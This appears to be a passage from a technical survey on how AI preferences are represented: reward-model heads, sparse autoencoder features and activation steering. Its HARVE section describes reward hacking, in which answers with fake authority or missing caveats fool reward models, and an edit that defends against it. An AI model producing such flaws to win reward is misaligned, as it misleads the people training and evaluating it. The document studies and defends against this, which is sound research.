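How simple the preference looks depends on the layer. Probing the final activation reveals one direction with perfect accuracy. At the early layer, a linear probe explains none of the variance if the four cases are equally common, but probes trained separately on the two kinds of prompt both recover the length coordinate, with opposite signs. Steering the early layer with a small upward push on $\ell$ raises the score of a short answer if the prompt calls for a long one, but lowers it if the prompt calls for a short one. Pushing $m$ upwards raises every score.

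### ArmoRM: 19 heads and a gate

Some developers build the dependence on the prompt into the head instead. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, started from a reward model with a single head, built on Llama-3 8B, and froze its layers. They fitted 19 linear heads to ratings of attributes such as helpfulness, truthfulness and verbosity. They then trained a gate, a small network that reads the prompt and decides how much each head counts. The resulting model, ArmoRM, has the score

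$$r(x,y) = \Big(\sum_{k=1}^{19} c_k(x)\,w_k\Big)\cdot h(x,y)$$

up to a constant for each prompt. Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, and $c_k(x)$ is the coefficient of head $k$, including a correction that reduces the influence of verbosity.

For any one prompt, the sum in brackets is a fixed vector, so one direction ranks all the responses. The vector changes with the prompt but stays within a space of at most 19 dimensions. A researcher who compares responses to the same prompt will find a single reward direction each time, and will see that the direction changes only by comparing across prompts.

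ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for the single-head model it started from. Accuracy on difficult chat pairs rose from 65.1% to 76.8%, while accuracy on ordinary chat pairs fell slightly. Wang and colleagues froze the layers, so both models had the same activations, which evidently contained useful information that the original head was not using. The improvement doesn't show that more than one direction is needed to use that information, because the new heads and the gate were also trained on additional data. Testing that would require comparing ArmoRM with a single new head trained on the same data.

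Some of the nineteen named heads also overlap, so they are not nineteen separate preferences. Wang and colleagues' online documentation for the model lists two heads that predict helpfulness ratings from different datasets, two that predict instruction following, and several that predict some kind of overall quality.

The heads' names can also mislead. In the documentation's example, the prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful", but the code-complexity head has the largest coefficient, at 0.199, followed by verbosity at −0.109. The prompt has nothing to do with code, so this head must be contributing something other than what its name suggests. Each head is named after the ratings it learned to predict, and those ratings covered only certain kinds of text.

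Checking whether a head measures the attribute it is labeled with requires pairs that differ mainly in that attribute. Agreement with overall preference is a poor test. If people prefer the shorter response in 65% of pairs, a head that measures verbosity perfectly will rank the preferred response higher only 35% of the time. An auditor using this test might wrongly conclude that the head is broken.

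### Findings that the architecture does not guarantee

Evidence for a simple preference has to come from results that could have turned out otherwise. For a reward model, these would include:

- One direction predicts the score at earlier layers, before the network has finished combining the prompt and the response.
- Reward models trained from the same starting point, with different random seeds or different data, arrive at similar directions.
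- The reward direction lines up with concepts that researchers defined from other data.
- The final activations vary along only a few directions, although the head needs just one of them.

Nadaf (2026) reports results relevant to the first and third in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models. The tests covered two 8-billion-parameter models, ArmoRM and a single-head Skywork model, on about 695 RewardBench pairs each.

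To see when the preference forms, Nadaf projected the residual stream at each layer onto $w$ and found the first layer where the gap between the preferred and rejected responses reached half its final value. In Skywork, this happened 90–93% of the way through the network on average. For ArmoRM, which has no single $w$, Nadaf used the average of the 19 heads and got 64–78%. Projecting onto Skywork's $w$ therefore reveals little about its preference until near the end of the network. An earlier layer might still encode the preference along another direction, and training a new probe at each layer would test this.

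Nadaf extracted directions for six concepts from contrasting examples and measured their cosines with $w$. In Skywork, the cosines ranged from 0.245 for hedging to 0.340 for agreement, far above what unrelated directions would give. However, the cosine for confidence was 0.261, nearly the same as for its opposite, hedging. The six directions probably share something that comes from how the examples were built, much like the shared writing style in Gangloff's concept vectors.

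Nadaf also added each concept direction to the residual stream in varying amounts. Skywork's score changed linearly, which Nadaf takes as a strong sign that the model represents the concept linearly. But close to a linear head, adding any vector changes the score linearly, with a slope of $|w|$ times the cosine. The results fit this closely, as the slope divided by the cosine is between 2.8 and 3.0 for all six concepts. A random direction would be a useful control.

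### Which layers write the score, and which compute it

The residual stream is the sum of the input and the output of each attention and feed-forward layer, so its projection onto $w$ splits into one term for each of these. The terms add up to the actual score once we divide each by the size of the final stream. Nadaf found that the last feed-forward layer was among the ten largest terms in at least 192 of 200 pairs, for both models and for helpfulness, safety and correctness.

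Nadaf then measured causal effects by patching. While the model read the preferred response, the library replaced one layer's output with its output for the rejected response and recorded how much the score changed. On a helpfulness pair in Skywork, the last three feed-forward layers had the largest terms in the decomposition (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91), but the largest patching effects came from the first two feed-forward layers (30.31 and 11.53) and the first attention layer (6.09).

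Across all 64 layers, the rank correlation between the two measures averaged −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. Each average covers three correlations, each from a single pair of responses, so the exact values mean little.

The decomposition and patching will inevitably disagree somewhat, because the decomposition identifies the layers that write the score in its final form, while patching also identifies the layers that write the values used to compute it. In the length example, the decomposition attributes the entire reward to the layer that writes $m$ and none to the layers that wrote $t$ and $\ell$, even though swapping $\ell$ for its opposite reverses the reward.

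It is harder to explain why patching the late layers had almost no effect. Nadaf suggests that parallel paths in the network compensate for the change. But only the normalization and the head follow the last feed-forward layer, so no other layer can compensate for a change to its output. Replacing that output at the last token should change the score by roughly the size of the layer's term.

The disagreement may come from how the library aligns the two responses. It copies outputs position by position and stops where the shorter text ends. If the rejected response is shorter, the last token of the preferred response keeps its original output. Patching the last feed-forward layer then has no effect, however much that layer contributes, because the head reads only the last token. Repeating the test on responses of equal length, or aligning them at the end, would show how much of the disagreement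 remains.

### Heads with a hidden layer

A reward head can also be a small network. With one hidden layer, the score is

$$r = v\cdot f(Wh + c) + b$$

where $f$ is a nonlinear function. In general, no direction in $h$ gives this score exactly. But the head's own hidden units, $f(Wh + c)$, now have the direction $v$, so the same guarantee returns one step later.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, compared heads for a reward model that judges responses about images. These are the overall accuracies on one benchmark:

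| Reward head | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One linear layer | 71.2% |
| Two layers, no nonlinearity | 71.7% |
| Two layers with SiLU | 76.5% |
| Three layers with SiLU | 71.4% |
| Four layers with SiLU | 69.1% |
| Five layers with SiLU | 73.5% |

SiLU is a common nonlinear function. Without a nonlinear function between them, two layers multiply out to a single weight vector, which would explain why the first two rows are close. The gain in the third row suggests that a linear readout left some preference information unused. But every head with three or more layers could represent what the two-layer head computes, or come very close, and all of them did worse. Differences of several points may therefore reflect how well training went, so they are a poor guide to how many directions it takes to represent the preference.

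Other designs keep a linear layer but give it several outputs. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward produces five scores, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Once a developer combines these with fixed weights, the combined score again corresponds to a single direction. A linear head on the latents of a sparse autoencoder also has a single reward direction, but in the space of latents.

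### Rewards from token probabilities

Some reward models have no head at all. An implicit reward model scores a response by how much more likely the trained language model is to write it than a reference model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here π and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the two models assign to the response, and β sets the scale. The logarithm is a sum over the tokens in the response, and each term uses a different activation and a different output vector, so there may be no fixed direction in the last activation that predicts this score.

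Razin and colleagues trained explicit reward models, which have a linear head, and implicit reward models from the same six language models, using the same data and loss. They trained one set on general conversations and another on math.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Similar conversations | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Conversations | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
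| Conversations | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Math | Similar math | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Math | Math from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | Conversations and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models were more accurate than the implicit ones on new wording, but not on new subjects. Razin and colleagues attribute the difference on new wording to what training changes in each kind of model. An explicit model's linear head applies one vector to an activation that largely reflects meaning, so a paraphrase gets a similar score. Training an implicit model raises the probability of particular tokens, which can lower the probability of other tokens that would have meant the same thing. In a small experiment, they trained models to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. On paraphrases, the explicit models were 100% accurate and the implicit ones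 were about 2% accurate.

Good generalization across wordings therefore comes partly from the design of the head. It shows that the model's activations for paraphrases are close together, but not that the preference has few parts.

A third option is to ask a language model whether a response is good and use the probability of "Yes" as the reward. If nearly all the probability goes to "Yes" and "No", the reward reduces to the two-token formula and depends on a single direction, $u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}$. Razin and colleagues found that their main conclusions about explicit reward models also held for this kind of model.

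### Editing the reward head with HARVE

Although the existence of $w$ is no discovery, knowing it exactly is useful. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, edit it to make reward models harder to fool. They built 1,203 pairs of a good answer and a "hacked" one, which looks similar but contains a flaw such as a fake authority or a missing caveat. Their method has four steps:

1. Pick the three or four kinds of flaw that the reward model handles worst.
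2. For each kind, keep only the training pairs where the model scored the hacked answer higher.
3. Average the hacked-minus-good differences in the final activation to get a direction $v_k$.
4. Subtract from $w$ a multiple of its projection onto the space these directions span:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

where $P$ projects onto that space. With α = 1, this gives the same scores as deleting the space from every activation, as in the null-space correction for length bias.

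The effect on the training pairs follows from $w_{\text{new}}\cdot v_k = (1-\alpha)\,w\cdot v_k$. Setting α = 1 removes the hacked answers' average advantage, and a larger α gives the good answers an advantage. Liu and colleagues chose values between 1.10 and 2.50. Because the effect on the training pairs is guaranteed, the edit has to be tested on new pairs, where accuracy on the targeted flaws rose by more than 20 points on average over eight reward models. The edit beat fine-tuning on the same training examples in all eight.

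Side effects were modest. Accuracy on the other kinds of flaw rose in five models and fell in three, by up to 1.9 points. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, accuracy rose in seven of the eight models, but Liu and colleagues had taken RM-Bench results into account when choosing α, so RM-Bench is not an independent test.

Two of their interpretations go beyond what the method can show. They report that the hacking directions have an average cosine of +0.24 with $w$ when computed only from pairs that fooled the model, compared with −0.05 for all pairs. They take this as a sign that the fooled pairs isolate what the model rewards. But a pair fools the model exactly when its difference has a positive projection onto $w$, so the average over such pairs has to be positive.

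They also conclude that reward hacking occupies a multidimensional subspace. They built the subspace from one direction per kind of flaw and discarded only exact duplicates, so its dimension is essentially the number of kinds they picked. The success of the edit doesn't show that reward hacking is multidimensional either, because $Pw$ is a single vector and the edit changes every score along that one direction. They could count dimensions by testing whether a direction from one kind of flaw also fixes the others.

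Liu and colleagues did not train a language model against the edited reward. That is an important next test because of Lamparth and colleagues' results on bias substitution.

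## Sparse autoencoder size and the number of preference features

A linear probe or a reward head turns a preference into a single number, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits each activation into entries from a dictionary of thousands of directions. Researchers then pick out the entries that seem related to preference and sometimes count them. That count can be too low or too high, and it depends heavily on the dictionary size they chose.

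### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of numbers $f$, one for each latent (dictionary entry), and the decoder uses them to rebuild the activation:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either inactive or positive. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one latent. Training adjusts the weights to minimize

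$$|x - \hat{x}|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most latents to zero on any given input. Shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening the columns to match would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so developers often fix the length of each column at one. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty and instead keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the others to zero.

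Training uses no preference labels, and researchers set the number of latents and the sparsity level in advance. The reconstruction error doesn't reveal the right number of latents either. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, whose activations have 768 numbers. These are five of the eight:

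| Latents in dictionary | Active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The error falls at every step, and no size stands out as the correct one.

### How one preference becomes three latents

Suppose a model stores general helpfulness along a direction $g$, and politeness, detail and correctness along $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$. All four directions are perpendicular and have length one. Each helpful answer in the data excels at exactly one of the three qualities and has activation $2g + s_i$, where $s_i$ is the direction for that quality.

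If a small dictionary can use only one latent for these answers, the best direction for that latent lies mostly along $g$ and captures 87% of their squared length. A researcher would probably label that latent "helpful answer".

A larger dictionary can have a separate latent for each kind of answer, along $2g + s_1$, $2g + s_2$ and $2g + s_3$. One active latent then reconstructs each answer exactly, and the labels become "polite", "detailed" and "correct". Training favors these three latents even when there is room for a fourth. Four latents could match the model's own directions, but each answer would then need two active latents, with values of 2 and 1, for a penalty of 3. The penalty with one combined latent is √5, about 2.24.

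Suppose the model's preference depends only on $g$. The model then has one preference direction, but the larger dictionary yields three "preference latents". Their directions have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, which is a warning sign that they may not represent separate preferences.

Feature splitting, in which a larger sparse autoencoder divides one feature into several, can occur even when the data have no finer structure to find. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a review by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a test by Makelov and colleagues on data from two round clusters in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower training loss than the best dictionary with two.

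A large dictionary can also give combinations of features their own latents. Leask and colleagues use the example of three colors and three shapes, which need six latents if each color and each shape gets one, but nine if each colored shape does. If responses vary in tone, length, accuracy and format, with three levels of each, twelve latents could describe them all. Giving each combination its own latent would take 81, but the SAE could then describe any response with one active latent instead of four.

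### How a specific latent silences a general one

Suppose a dictionary has a "helpful answer" latent along $g$ and a "correct answer" latent along $s$, and every correct answer in the data is also helpful. In 15% of texts, the answer is helpful but not correct, and the activation is $g$. In 5%, it is both, and the activation is $g + s$. The other 80% contain neither.

If each latent matches its own direction, both are active on a correct answer, and the average penalty is 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.25. The loss is lower if the encoder turns the "helpful" latent off whenever $s$ is present, and the "correct" latent points along $g + s$ to make up for it. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the average penalty falls to 0.20. (If decoder columns must have length one, the "correct" latent needs a value of 1.41 and the average is 0.22, which is still an improvement.)

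In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this "feature absorption". They prove that in a setup like this one, the penalty falls steadily as the specific latent takes over more of the general direction. Shi and colleagues point out that the proof only compares solutions within one family, with perpendicular features of equal strength, so it doesn't establish that the best possible dictionary would show absorption.

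Small experiments suggest that training does find such solutions. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on data built from four known features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the specific feature's latent absorbed the general feature. When the specific feature came with the general one only 95% of the time, the absorption was partial, and the general latent dropped to 0.67 of its usual value. A TopK-style SAE, which has no penalty term, also showed absorption.

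Absorption can make a preference look reversed. For example, when people choose a correct answer over a merely polite one, absorption can leave the "helpful answer" latent inactive on the chosen answer and active on the rejected one. If such pairs are common enough, a researcher who compares the latent's activity on chosen and rejected answers will conclude that people dislike helpfulness.

### First letters in Gemma-2-2B

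Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real language model, Gemma-2-2B, using the task of identifying a word's first letter, where they knew the right answer for every word. They used Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. For each letter, they trained a linear probe and found the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. None of the SAEs matched the probes' accuracy.

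One latent looked like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, was 0.81, and it was active on most S words but not on "short". A second latent was active on "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the first latent's, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction.

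When Chanin and colleagues set the "short" latent to zero, the score of the correct letter fell by more than 6 relative to the other letters. No other latent had an effect above 0.5. When they removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. The model was evidently getting the first letter of "short" from a latent that people would label with the word's meaning.

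They also measured how often absorption happens. For each letter, they looked for words that the probe classified correctly but every latent for that letter missed. They counted a case as absorption if a single other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and pointed partly along the probe's direction. The rate rose with dictionary size and with sparsity. Shi and colleagues put the highest average rates at about 0.35, or around a third of the words the probe classified correctly.

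Chanin and colleagues consider that figure an underestimate because it excludes cases where several latents share the absorption or the main latent is only weakened. It could also be too high, because they set its thresholds by hand and, as Shi and colleagues note, there is no estimate of false positives. The real-model tests cover only spelling. Absorption needs a specific feature that nearly always occurs with a general one, which seems likely for "correct" and "helpful", but nobody can check a preference latent against a list of right answers, as they can with spelling.

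One SAE also split the letter L into two latents, one for lowercase and one for uppercase. Using both raised the F1 score by about 0.08 over the better one alone, and each additional latent added less than 0.01.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes by inserting latents from a large SAE into a small one. A latent that improves the reconstruction adds information the small SAE lacked, while one that worsens it mostly duplicates information already there. The cosine similarity between decoder directions predicted the outcome well, and they counted a latent as new if its cosine similarity with every latent in the small SAE was below 0.7.

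By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary were new compared with the dictionary half its size. Adding these latents to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. One of them was for the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity to its closest counterparts was only about 0.3. Changing the random starting weights mattered much less than changing the size. Between two dictionaries of equal size with different starting weights, 94% of latents had a counterpart.

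The small dictionary was therefore incomplete. To test whether a large dictionary's latents are basic units, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a 49,152-latent dictionary. This meta-SAE had 2,304 "meta-latents", about four active at a time, and explained 55% of the variance in those directions. The latent for Albert Einstein split into several meta-latents, including ones for scientists, famous people, German and words starting with E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

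These results show that many latents can be described as combinations, but not that the model combines them this way. The meta-SAE leaves 45% of the variance unexplained, and Shi and colleagues note that reconstructing decoder weights doesn't test activations or interventions. Similarity is also continuous, so a threshold other than 0.7 would give a different number of new latents.

### SARM, SAFER and SparseRM

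Three recent methods apply SAEs to preferences, and each works with a definite number of latents.

| Method | Dictionary size | Latents used | What determines that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARM (from Llama-3 8B) | 65,536 | 192 active at a time | the TopK setting |
| SAFER | 16,384 | 32 | a cutoff on GPT-4o's ratings |
| SparseRM | published SAEs | 256 | the top 128 in each direction |

In all three cases, the researchers' settings determine the number, so none of them measures how many preferences a model has.

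SARM, introduced by Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, puts an SAE inside a reward model. They trained a TopK SAE on a middle layer of a Llama-3 model, using the last token of each sentence. They then discarded the layers above, froze the encoder, and trained the layers below together with a linear head on the latents. The reward is a weighted sum of the active latents, so each latent's contribution is easy to see.

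Zhang and colleagues also varied the dictionary size, using a 3-billion-parameter base model. The score on *RewardBench 2* stayed between 62.5 and 63.9 as the dictionary grew from 24,576 to 73,728 latents, and between 62.0 and 62.9 as the number of active latents rose from 48 to 240. Accuracy therefore doesn't depend much on dictionary size, but the preference latents could still differ from one size to another. This suggests that accuracy can't help a researcher choose between dictionaries that would give different counts of preference latents.

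The pretrained dictionary does improve the score, which fell from 73.6 to 68.4 when Zhang and colleagues replaced the encoder in their larger model with a randomly initialized layer. But training the layers below the encoder changes the activations that the SAE was built to reconstruct, and the reward objective includes no reconstruction error to keep the SAE accurate as they change. Zhang and colleagues sensibly labeled the latents after this training, though the active latents may no longer describe the activation faithfully.

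In *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the aim is to find the preference pairs that matter most for safety. The researchers trained an SAE on a reward model's activations and gave each latent the score

$$s_i = \frac{A_i^+ - A_i^-}{A_i^+ + A_i^- + C}$$

where $A_i^+$ and $A_i^-$ are the latent's total activation over all chosen and all rejected responses, and $C$ is the average of their sum over the latents. They took the latents with the largest scores in either direction, had GPT-4o rate how relevant each was to safety from 1 to 5, and kept the 32 that got a 5. A score of this kind would be negative for the absorbed "helpful answer" latent described above.

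The selected latents identified pairs that affected safety much more than ordinary chat. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the researchers flipped the labels of the 5% of pairs that the latents ranked as most important for safety, then retrained. The safety score fell from 92.3 to 71.8, while the chat score hardly changed (89.4 to 91.3). When they flipped random pairs instead, safety was 92.8. Flipping pairs chosen by the size of the reward gap lowered safety to 77.7 but also lowered chat to 57.5.

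These experiments used 16,384 latents, but one comparison left out the stage of training the dictionary on safety data. With 5% of labels flipped, this version lowered safety to 73.8, almost as far as the full method did. With only 0.5% flipped, it lowered safety to 91.1, compared with 83.1 for the full method. So a second dictionary could find much the same set of pairs, although it was worse at ranking the most important ones first.

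Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built SparseRM, a small reward model, on published SAEs for Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models. They picked the 128 latents that were active more often on preferred responses and the 128 that were active more often on rejected ones. They then projected each response's activation onto the 256 decoder directions and trained a small network on the results. With about 1,000 labelled pairs, SparseRM was the most accurate of the reward models they compared on truthfulness, and it beat most of the others on two safety datasets.

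Projecting the activation, instead of using the latents' values, avoids part of the absorption problem. In the earlier example, the "helpful answer" latent is off for a correct answer, but the activation $g + s$ still has a projection of 1 onto $g$. Absorption can still affect which latents are selected, because selection depends on when they are active. Any 256 directions retain much of the information in the activation, so the fair comparisons for SparseRM are 256 random directions and a plain probe on the whole activation.

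### Three ways to get the wrong count

A dictionary that is too small can merge several preferences into one latent. Suppose correctness and politeness are two perpendicular directions of equal strength. Both occur in 40% of texts, and each occurs alone in 5%. A single latent halfway between them captures 94% of the squared length. But it has the same value on a rude, correct answer and a polite, wrong one, so it can't show which quality people prefer. Shi and colleagues attribute this merging, known as hedging, to the reconstruction term. It gets stronger as the dictionary shrinks. Allowing too few latents to be active at once can also produce mixtures.

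A merged latent can be accurate. Shi and colleagues point out that the model itself may merge correlated features. If the model represents "correct and polite" along one direction and never separates them, a single latent describes it correctly. Checking this requires examining the model on texts that have one quality without the other.

A dictionary that is too large has the opposite problem: it can split one preference among many latents. SARM may contain an example. Five of its latents with negative weights have harm-related labels: derogatory or offensive content, harmful advice, violence and crime, instructions for illegal acts, and taking risks despite the consequences. These could be five separate preferences, or one dislike of harmful content in five settings. Measuring the cosines between their decoder directions would help distinguish these possibilities, as would testing whether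 their weights can be varied independently without losing accuracy.

Curved features also inflate the count. For example, models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and an SAE can cover that circle with many latents, each active on a small part of it. If a model represented degrees of formality along a curve, an SAE could similarly split one graded preference into a dozen latents.

The third error is in the labels. In most of these studies, a language model describes each latent from a handful of texts on which it is active, and the description tends to make the texts sound more alike than they are. In SARM, GPT-4o described one latent as "ethical considerations", but the example texts for that latent include the stock closing line "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The "derogatory and offensive" latent is active on a mild joke about sausages and on advice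 to live frugally under an alias. The same sentence about reusable code is an example for both "calculations and programming" and "general advice".

GPT-4o described SAFER's top-ranked latent as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, but the latent's score is +0.59, which by definition means that it is more active on the chosen, safer responses. It may be active whenever a response discusses harmful material, including in refusals that name the harm. GPT-4o and human raters agreed exactly on safety relevance for over 80% of latents in that study. This shows that they read the examples the same way, but it doesn't show that the description holds for other texts.

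People can write convincing descriptions even for meaningless directions. Shi and colleagues recount a 2021 experiment on BERT by Bolukbasi and colleagues, in which annotators looked for patterns in the sentences that scored highest on a given direction. The annotators found a pattern in 80% of cases for the model's own coordinates and 82% for random directions, but in only 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. Automated scores have a similar weakness. In a 2026 test by Korznikov and colleagues, SAEs that had parts frozen at their random starting values, or kept close to them, scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

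A label is more trustworthy if it predicts the latent's activity on new texts. These should include texts that fit the label, to test for absorption, and near misses, to test for a mixture. For the label "ethical considerations", a near miss would be a polite closing line with no ethical content.

### Comparing one latent, several latents and a probe

The simplest way to check a count of preference features is to measure how a probe's accuracy grows with the number of latents it uses. A researcher fits a small probe to the best single latent, then to the best two, and so on, and compares the results with a linear probe on the full activation. Splitting and absorption produce different patterns of accuracy.

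Both examples here use pairs of one helpful and one unhelpful answer. In the splitting example, a third of the helpful answers are polite, a third are detailed and a third are correct. Used alone, the "correct" latent properly ranks the third of pairs whose helpful answer is correct and performs at chance on the rest, so its accuracy is 67%. In the second example, a general "helpful" latent exists, but twenty specific latents have each absorbed 2% of the helpful answers.

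| Readout | Split into three | Absorbed by twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Best latent | 67% | 80% |
| Best 2 | 83% | 81% |
| Best 3 | 100% | 82% |
| Best 21 | 100% | 100% |
| Linear probe | 100% | 100% |

As latents are added, a few large gains in F1 score followed by a plateau indicate splitting. Many tiny gains that leave the score well below the probe's indicate absorption. Chanin and colleagues counted an extra latent as part of a split if it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. With either splitting or absorption, a single direction in the activations is enough, so the number of latents needed isn't the number of preference dimensions.

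The next step is to repeat this with dictionaries of several sizes. If the best latent is nearly as accurate as the probe at every size, the finding probably doesn't depend on dictionary size. If the number of latents needed keeps growing while the probe's accuracy stays the same, that number mostly reflects dictionary size. No single size seems safe to choose in advance, because Leask and colleagues tested eight classification datasets and found that larger dictionaries made the best latent more accurate on some and less accurate on others.

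Experiments should also vary sparsity. Chanin and colleagues found that with few active latents, a letter latent was seldom active on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. With many active latents, it missed fewer of the right words but was active on more of the wrong ones. The best sparsity level also differed between letters, so it may well differ between preferences.

When autoencoders are trained with different random seeds, it helps to compare both their individual latents and the space those latents span. Shi and colleagues describe work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which the latents that reappeared across training runs carried most of the information relevant to predictions. The other latents had little effect individually but fell within subspaces that did reappear. A preference latent found in only one run could therefore be an arbitrary axis within a subspace that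 other runs also find.

The last check is a causal test in which a researcher sets the latent to zero while the model runs. The researcher also adds back the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so that nothing else changes. If more specific latents have absorbed some of the general latent's cases, this will change the model's choices on some inputs but not on others where the same preference applies. Deleting the probe's direction on the unaffected inputs shows whether the preference is still present there. A separate probe on the unreconstructed part is also useful, because that part may contain preference information that no latent captures.

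Chanin and colleagues tried to change the first letter that Gemma-2-2B reported for a word by switching off one letter's latent and switching on another's. This worked better with the 16,000-latent dictionaries than with the 65,000-latent ones. The reported letter changed completely for some words and not at all for others.

### Useful without being unique

Leask and colleagues take the view that a dictionary can be useful without being the only correct one, and recommend trying several sizes and keeping whichever suits the task. SAFER's results support this view, since it used its latents to find pairs that had a large and specific effect on safety, even though another dictionary might have divided safety up differently.

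The clearest demonstration may be SHIFT, a method by Marks and colleagues that Shi and colleagues review. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize professions on data where gender predicted the answer perfectly. A person then examined the latents that influenced the classifier and deleted those that seemed irrelevant to profession (55 of 67 in a small Pythia model and 43 of 46 in Gemma-2-2B). On balanced data, accuracy for the lowest-scoring group rose from 24.4% to 76.0% in the Pythia model and from 18.2% to 50.0% in Gemma-2-2B. Deleting the same number of random latents made almost no difference.

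A plain probe is usually better than an SAE at detecting a preference that researchers can name in advance. Shi and colleagues cite tests by Kantamneni and colleagues in which ordinary logistic regression beat SAE-based probes on average, whether the data were scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or shifted. An SAE's main advantage is that it can suggest features nobody thought to look for. It is therefore useful for finding candidates for a second preference direction, such as a latent that matters only for condolence notes, which researchers can then test with pairs written for the purpose.

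## Steering along one direction, inside and outside the test setting

Researchers can use a probe, a reward head or a sparse autoencoder to find a candidate direction, then steer the model by adding that direction to its activations. If the model's choices change, the direction is sufficient to change them in that setting. The model may still make its choices in some other way when it isn't steered, and other directions may work just as well.

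### Building and scaling a steering vector

The standard steering method, contrastive activation addition, uses training prompts that each have one answer showing the target behavior and one that doesn't. The steering vector $s$ is the mean difference between the two answers' activations at one layer. While the model answers new prompts, the researcher adds $\lambda s$ to each activation $h$ at that layer, where $\lambda$ sets the strength.

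Gilg and colleagues use the weights of their utility probe as the steering vector. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) instead trains the vector on preference pairs, on the grounds that activations recorded while a model reads ready-made answers often represent the target behavior inaccurately. Each method produces one vector per behavior, so its output can't show how many directions the behavior involves.

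Studies also lack a common unit for steering strength. Some add the raw average difference, while Gilg and colleagues express strength as a fraction of the average length of an activation. *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (2025) picks the candidate vector with the largest projection onto the average activation over preferred responses, then rescales it to the length of that average. This rule could favor the wrong candidate, because the average activation mostly reflects what all responses have in common rather than what separates preferred from rejected ones.

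The size of a reported effect also depends on the test pairs, because the same steering looks much stronger when the model is nearly indifferent between two options than when it already strongly prefers one. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* explains its S-shaped response by proposing that steering adds a constant to the log odds of a behavior, whatever the input. A constant of 2 would raise a 50% choice to 88%, but a 95% choice only to 99%.

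### Steering Gemma's choices between tasks

Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma-3-27B at layer 23 while it chose between two tasks, adding the preference vector at the tokens of one task and subtracting it at the tokens of the other. The probability that Gemma chose the steered task rose from about 0.01 at −6% strength to about 0.99 at +6%. The effect was similar when one task was harmful and the other harmless. Random directions of the same size had no effect.

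The two probabilities are one measurement, because boosting task A while suppressing task B is the same intervention as steering task B with the opposite sign, and the researchers pooled both orders and both positions. The two values therefore have to add up to 1, and both would be 0.5 if steering had no effect. Steering still gives nearly complete control over the choice, since Gemma picks the boosted task 99% of the time instead of half the time.

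Gilg and colleagues chose the layer with a 50-pair sweep and then tested it on 150 pairs from the same pool of 1,000 tasks. Two pairs appeared in both sets, and 38 of the 150 contained a task from the sweep. The sweep stopped at 5%, but they extended the range to 6% after seeing the results on the larger set, so they call the range exploratory. None of this is likely to explain an effect so large, but the exact endpoints probably overstate it slightly.

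Steering only one of the two tasks had about half the effect, with a swing of 0.498. When both tasks were harmless, a negative push could stop the model from choosing a task at all, but a positive push made the task only slightly more likely to be chosen. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Gemma already values most harmless tasks highly, so a positive push can't raise their value much. Another possibility is that any push makes the task text harder to process, which would add to the effect of a negative push and cancel part of a positive one. The random directions in the two-task test can't rule this out, because equal damage to both tasks would cancel out.

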